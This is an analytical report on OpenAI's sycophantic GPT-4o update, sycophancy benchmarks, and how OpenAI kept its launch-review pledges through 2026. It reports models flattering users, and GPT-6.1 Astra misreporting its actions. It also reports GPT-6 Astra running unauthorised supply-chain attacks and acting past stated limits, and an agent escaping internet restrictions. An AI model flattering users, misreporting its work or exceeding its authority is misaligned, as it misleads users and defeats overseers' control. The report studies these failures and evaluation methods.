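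This finding is compatible with OpenAI's explanation. Yang and colleagues looked for the source of most of a model's sycophancy, whereas OpenAI was explaining why one version was more sycophantic than the last. Their models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and learned from fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers, while OpenAI used live ratings as a reward. Most of a fault can come from a model's early training, and a company can still make it noticeably worse by adding a badly weighted reward.

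The Tülu results show why one test isn't enough. Between the two stages, the model became more likely to agree with users' opinions, less likely to abandon a correct answer, and stayed about as likely to protect users' self-image. A developer who ran only SycEval would have reported an improvement. Developers also have to test the finished model, even if the last stage of training had nothing to do with pleasing users. OLMo's opinion score rose by nearly 12 points in its last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check.

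### Whether these tests would have caught the update

Nobody outside OpenAI can now run these tests on HH, so any answer is partly a guess. SycEval would probably have been poor at detecting the problem, because the main complaint about HH was that it praised weak ideas and endorsed people's feelings, and a model can do both while sticking to the right answer in maths. The opinion test is closer to that complaint, but many models already score above 90% on it, so a worse version would be hard to distinguish.

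ELEPHANT would have had the best chance of the three, because it measures validation directly and is large enough to detect small changes. Suppose the March version validated users in 75% of its answers to the 3,027 requests. The standard error of the difference between two versions would be about

√(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 3,027) ≈ 0.011

or 1.1 percentage points. OpenAI would then have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 3 points. With Google's 48 hacking challenges, by the same kind of calculation, it would have taken a rise of about 28. Tests of behaviour can be much more sensitive than tests of dangerous capabilities, because ordinary requests are so much easier to collect and grade.

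However, a high validation score doesn't prove harm. A grieving user may need sympathy, and a model that always challenged people would be unpleasant and often wrong. Tests that only penalise agreement can encourage constant disagreement. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that a model should still be able to revise its answer when the user is right, so a good test has to include cases where the user's objection is correct.

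None of the three tests directly measures whether praise is proportionate, though disproportionate praise was HH's most visible fault. Anthropic has since tried to measure this on real conversations, in a 2026 study (quoted by Willison) of people who asked Claude for personal guidance. It used an automatic classifier to assess whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, matched its praise to the merit of the idea and spoke frankly. The study found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

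Those figures show how an average can hide the worst cases. An update that doubled sycophancy in conversations about spirituality might barely change the overall rate if few people discussed the subject. Yet some of the most alarming reports about GPT-4o involved beliefs about spirits and hidden messages. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) makes the related argument that how readily a model gives way depends on the task, the model and the kind of pressure. A launch review therefore needs separate results for the subjects where flattery is most dangerous.

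The length of the test conversation also matters. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) cites the GPT-4o rollback and criticises earlier studies for testing only factual questions with a single exchange. It introduces SYCON-Bench, which tests free conversation over several turns. Larger models were up to 81.4% less sycophantic than smaller ones in the same family, and models trained to reason were up to 21.6% less sycophantic than those that weren't. These results are encouraging, but HH was supposed to be better at science and maths than its predecessor and still flattered people more.

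Later research also supports treating a warmer personality as a risk in itself. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic (*Nature*, cited in *Pander Score*, 2026). A developer that plans to make its model friendlier should now expect this side effect and test for it.

### What a behaviour review needs

OpenAI had identified sycophancy as a behaviour to avoid and had discussed the risk, but it had no launch test for it. The obvious remedy is a specific test for each failure the company already knows about, with a limit that staff set before they see the results. The limit has to include a comparison with a fixed reference, such as human answers or an older version that behaved well. If OpenAI had compared the update, HH, only with the previous version, GG, it could have missed any sycophancy already present in GG.

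Changes to training can suggest further tests. When a team adds a reward for user approval, someone should ask how a model could win approval without being more useful. It could flatter people, for example, or tell them that a job is finished when it isn't. A reviewer can write a test for each of these behaviours before training starts.

No list of checks will cover every failure, so OpenAI was right to have experts talk to the model. But it had no rule for what to do when the experts' judgment conflicted with the quantitative results. A sensible rule would be to pause the launch when an expert objects until someone has tested that specific objection, and not to dismiss the objection because of results that don't measure the problem.

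This need not take long. The testers could write 200 prompts that they think will show the fault, collect answers from both versions and ask people to judge them without knowing which version produced them. If the share of flattering answers rose from 30% to 45%, the difference would be about three standard errors, which is strong evidence that the update made the model more flattering. If the share did not rise, the company could launch with more confidence, having tested the testers' concern fairly.

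OpenAI also expanded the update from a small A/B test to all its users in two days. If it had instead given the update to 1% of them for a week, a hundredth as many people would have been exposed to the fault. That would still have been about 5 million people, surely enough for somebody to notice the flattery, since the complaints in April began almost at once. A week is too short to reveal harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence, so the company would have to keep following some users after the full release.

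A rollback works best when the company has decided in advance what will trigger it. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it. The company had meant only to improve the length of the answers, but its automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged content. The rollback worked because OpenAI was already counting flags. To detect sycophancy this way, it would have to count something comparable in live conversations while properly protecting users' privacy.

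The company also has to know that the version it would roll back to is safe. For HH, that meant testing GG for sycophancy before the launch, when there was still time to prepare a better fallback. An emergency prompt also needs testing, as far as time allows. OpenAI could reasonably have released its Sunday night edit first and tested it the next morning, as long as someone was responsible for the testing.

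## What OpenAI promised about launch review, and what it did next

On 2 May 2025, days after it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised six changes to how it reviews and announces updates. It has since built better tests of behaviour and stopped at least one launch because of how a model behaved. It has mostly not kept its promise to list known limitations when it announces an update. Two of the promises concern internal work that outsiders can't observe.

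OpenAI set no deadlines or measures for these changes, so the middle column of the table is one reasonable reading of what it promised.

| Pledge | What would count as keeping it | Record up to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve behaviour explicitly for each launch, and let behaviour problems block it | A decision on behaviour for every update, and launches stopped despite good user data | One launch stopped, though the reasons are disputed. Outsiders can't see the approvals |
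| Add an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases | Volunteers try some updates before release, and OpenAI uses their feedback | Outsiders can't verify it |
| Give hands-on testing more weight | A tester's objection delays or changes an update that scored well | Outsiders can't verify it |
| Improve offline tests and A/B tests | Both kinds of test can detect the faults they missed in April 2025 | Largely kept |
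| Test better against the Model Spec, its description of intended behaviour | Tests that match the Spec's rules, including rules it had not tested before | Partly kept |
| Announce even subtle updates, with known limitations | A notice when each change happens, including what got worse | Announcements mostly kept, limitations mostly not |

### New tests for sycophancy

OpenAI's first visible step was to open its Safety Evaluations Hub, a public page of test results, on 14 May 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes OpenAI as saying that system cards describe a model at launch, while the hub lets the company share results "on an ongoing basis". Ongoing results would be useful for models that change every few weeks. But *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking* (2025) lists only four subjects at the hub's opening: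 harmful content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and instruction hierarchy (whose instructions a model follows when they conflict).

Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had said its tests for disallowed content and instruction hierarchy were already extensive, so the hub was partly a way to publish existing tests. A model as sycophantic as the April update could have done well on all four of the hub's subjects.

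In August 2025, OpenAI published sycophancy results in the system card for GPT-5. On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o (lower is better). OpenAI also graded a random sample of answers from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The second measurement is better evidence that OpenAI kept its pledge, because OpenAI was now using an A/B test to look for sycophancy, whereas the April test had recorded what users liked.

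There is reason for some caution about the figures, because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. A low score was partly evidence that the training had worked, as good user ratings had been for the April update. Outsiders also can't rerun OpenAI's test, and small details of such tests matter. SycEval, the test of whether a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, had found a difference between objections made before the model answers and those made afterwards. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that most of that difference came from whether the objection named a particular answer, and that moving the formatting instruction also changed how often models gave way.

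Comparing OpenAI's score with anyone else's would be harder still. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) reviewed earlier studies and found five main ways of measuring sycophancy, based on different ideas of what it is. Only one of the studies used human judges, and they rated the models' general performance. Even so, GPT-5 very probably flattered people less than GPT-4o did. Its score on the same test was almost two-thirds lower, and the sample of live answers also showed less sycophancy.

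### The warmer GPT-5 and the October repair

Some users found GPT-5 too formal, and on 15 August 2025, about a week after its launch, OpenAI made its personality warmer. The company announced the change on X, called it subtle, and reported that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, a failure it already knew about. It gave no figures, but the announcement and testing were close to what it had promised in May.

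The same version later did badly on tests that OpenAI had not yet written in August. For its October update, which was meant to help people in distress, OpenAI created one test of whether the model encourages unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and another on mental health, then ran both tests on the August and October versions. The table gives the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's rules, with figures from OpenAI's addendum comparing the two versions.

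| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Sexual exploitation | 78.5% | 91.0% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average use, so most people would have seen far fewer failures. It also says the tests are new and may change, so the direction of the improvement is more certain than its size.

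The scores don't show whether the warmer personality caused any of the August failures, because the comparison leaves out the version from before that change. OpenAI found no rise in sycophancy in a model that failed about half of a hard test on a closely related behaviour, so a developer that adds a test for its last mistake may still miss the next one.

OpenAI was also slow to extend its launch tests to emotional reliance. Nearly six months after the pledge, the company said in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, published with the October results, that it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. It has kept at least the mental health part of this later promise. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has a section on mental health tests with simulated users, and OpenAI ran similar tests on GPT-5.6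 that August.

### Tests against the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list three revisions to the Model Spec between September and December 2025 and another in August 2026. OpenAI revised it again in October 2026. Revising the Model Spec does not by itself fulfill the pledge, because OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that stating its goals "isn't enough on its own" without strong tests to support them.

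The best evidence for this pledge comes from 27 October 2025, when OpenAI added a section to the Spec discouraging language that could isolate people or make them rely emotionally on the model. It published results from its new test of emotional reliance the same day, so in this case people could read a rule and see how well the model followed it.

It is hard to do the same for the rest of the Spec, because OpenAI organizes its GPT-5.5 Instant card by type of risk, with sections on disallowed content, jailbreaks and health. To find out how well the model follows a particular rule, a reader has to work out which test, if any, covers that rule.

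The October 2026 revision may make this harder. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's notes, records that OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including honesty and care, and removed most of the detailed style guidance. It is much easier to write a test for a specific style rule than for "care", though broad values may well help a model in situations nobody foresaw.

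### What the release notes leave out

OpenAI began well. On 12 May 2025 it announced even a minor change to GPT-4o's instructions, which made the model more likely to call its image generator when a user wanted a picture. When it updated ChatGPT's voice mode in June, it listed the known limitations: the new version could cause small drops in audio quality, and it still occasionally produced sounds resembling adverts, gibberish or background music.

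But that same June, OpenAI withdrew the version of o4-mini that had set off its content monitoring. OpenAI's model release notes have an entry for the withdrawal but none for the release a few days earlier, so anyone relying on them learned about the new version only when OpenAI withdrew it.

A clearer lapse came in January 2026. On the 10th, OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time at two settings because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. It also mistakenly reduced the time at the Extended setting, which is for people who want more careful work. The first entry about these changes in its model release notes is dated 4 February, 25 days later, when OpenAI restored the Extended setting. Less reasoning can make answers worse, so people doing careful work had good reason to want to know about the reduction.

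OpenAI did announce most of its changes to ChatGPT's manner in 2026:

- In January it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by editing the system prompt.
- In February it made the same model more measured in tone.
- On 3 March it released GPT-5.3 Instant, with fewer caveats and dead ends.
- On 16 March it reduced that model's use of teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe".
- In May it made GPT-5.5 Instant easier to read, with fewer bullet points.
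- In October it made GPT-6's answers shorter and less flattering for free users and some others.

These short entries are more informative than OpenAI's note on the GPT-4o update of August 2024, but none of them includes a known limitation of the model's new behaviour. The October entries for GPT-6 and GPT-6 Pro in OpenAI's separate *ChatGPT release notes* likewise describe new features and better performance but no weaknesses in the models' behaviour.

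The omission matters most for the 29 October update, because OpenAI knew that GPT-6 Luna's factual errors had risen and reported this in the addendum to the system card. The release note, as Releasebot reproduces it, covers the shorter answers, the reduced flattery and the plans affected, but does not mention the rise in errors. A free user would not have learned about it from the note. OpenAI could have kept its promise by adding one sentence.

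OpenAI did describe the problem publicly, though, and in more detail than would fit in a release note. In May 2025 it said it wrote system cards for "big new launches". Its *Deployment safety* site, where it now collects the cards, lists two for updates to GPT-6 Luna in October 2026 alone. Researchers who read them get much better information about small updates than they did in early 2025, but most ChatGPT users will never open one.

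### Two updates released despite worse results

The first pledge is the most important and the hardest to judge. OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as concerns that can block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Releasing an update that is worse in some way doesn't necessarily breach this pledge. Nearly all updates involve some trade-off, so a rule against every such release would be foolish. Two cases from 2026 show how OpenAI has used its discretion.

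In August OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 Sol update despite its worse results on self-harm in simulated conversations. OpenAI's online experiments had not shown this decline. The decision resembles the one in April 2025, when OpenAI gave more weight to good data from real users than to a warning from inside the company. OpenAI handled it better this time, because it had measured the problem, published it and promised to keep monitoring. Releasing the update may also have been right, because simulated conversations can exaggerate a fault. But conversations about self-harm are a small part of ordinary use, so an online experiment can easily miss a decline in how the model handles them.

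In the other case, the October update to GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI accepted more factual errors in exchange for shorter answers and less flattery. Hallucination is first on the company's list of blocking concerns, but flattery was the fault that had led to the pledge. A reasonable reviewer might have made the same choice, although the pledge includes no guidance on how to weigh one behaviour against another.

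### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's own testing had shown more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests the new model did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to do more than it was authorised to do, without checking with the user.

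The model had improved in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the model wrote better, handled complex jobs on its own and was less likely to stop before finishing a task, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness". This persistence may be part of the explanation, because training an agent to keep going when it meets an obstacle could also teach it to treat a user's limits as obstacles. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said finding the right balance remains difficult, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

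OpenAI appears to have followed the behaviour rule here. It had named deception as a blocking concern in May 2025, and it cancelled this launch, at a commercial cost, after finding more deception in a model that was otherwise better. It said the cancellation was separate from its pause in training the same month, which came after an agent escaped its internet restrictions.

The summer's security incidents, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face, may well have had more to do with it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, said that the company now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and was training its models to be more honest about their actions. GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on honesty and on staying within limits, the qualities that the incidents had made urgent.

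Political pressure was also growing. A Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue agents that week. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight.

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra supports this second explanation. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model before its release in September. GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack (one that reaches its target through software the target relies on) in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued after testers had told it that anything not listed was out of bounds. Sometimes it reasoned that an action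 was outside its permitted scope and then went ahead. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. Still, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite these results, then scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks later over two faults, one of which was acting beyond its authority.

Either the newer model was much worse or OpenAI had raised its standard in the meantime. OpenAI also kept expanding what the older model could do. On 29 September, the day after the cancellation, it introduced "dots", agents powered by GPT-6 Astra that keep working between conversations. Users decide what a dot may do on its own, and OpenAI at first offered dots only to some subscribers on its more expensive plans. But the product depends heavily on the model staying within its limits.

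The decision satisfies the wording of the pledge but probably owes more to the incidents, though both could have contributed. After the incidents, OpenAI was looking hard for deception and unauthorised action, and since 2025 it had been committed to letting such findings stop a launch. There would be stronger evidence of the pledge's influence if OpenAI blocked an update that users liked because it flattered them or encouraged them to depend on it, with no security risk involved. OpenAI does not appear to have announced such a case.

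OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the regression, keep the same base model for later versions, and use rewards to train the right behaviour. Repairs before launch, like the one OpenAI made to GPT-6.2's refusals, are likely to be more common than cancellations and harder for outsiders to notice.

### Promises that outsiders cannot check

When OpenAI pledged an alpha phase, it said only that it planned one "in some cases". Its model release notes up to mid-November 2026 don't mention an alpha phase for any change to ChatGPT's behaviour. This is only weak evidence that none took place, since a company can test with volunteers without mentioning it there.

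The pledge about hands-on testing is similarly hard to verify. If OpenAI had delayed or changed a high-scoring update because an experienced tester disliked it, that would be evidence for the pledge, but the public would probably not have heard about it. OpenAI did work with more than 170 mental health experts on the October 2025 update, so it was willing to use expert judgement to improve a model, but this doesn't show that testers gained more say in the final decision to launch, the step that had gone wrong in April.

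Outsiders also cannot see whether anyone formally approves a model's behaviour before each launch. Independent evaluators may not fill this gap, because OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes their work as providing evidence about critical capabilities and safeguards, and a flattering personality is neither. Outside researchers can test a version for sycophancy only after its public release, and their results would not show what OpenAI knew when it approved the launch. By comparison, anyone could easily check whether xAI kept its promise to publish Grok's system prompts.

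OpenAI already writes addenda for small updates, so it could make its promises checkable with little extra work. Each addendum could include a paragraph on who approved the model's behaviour, which results had got worse, whether any tester had objected, and why the company went ahead. For the October update to GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI would have had to explain why it accepted more factual errors in exchange for less flattery.
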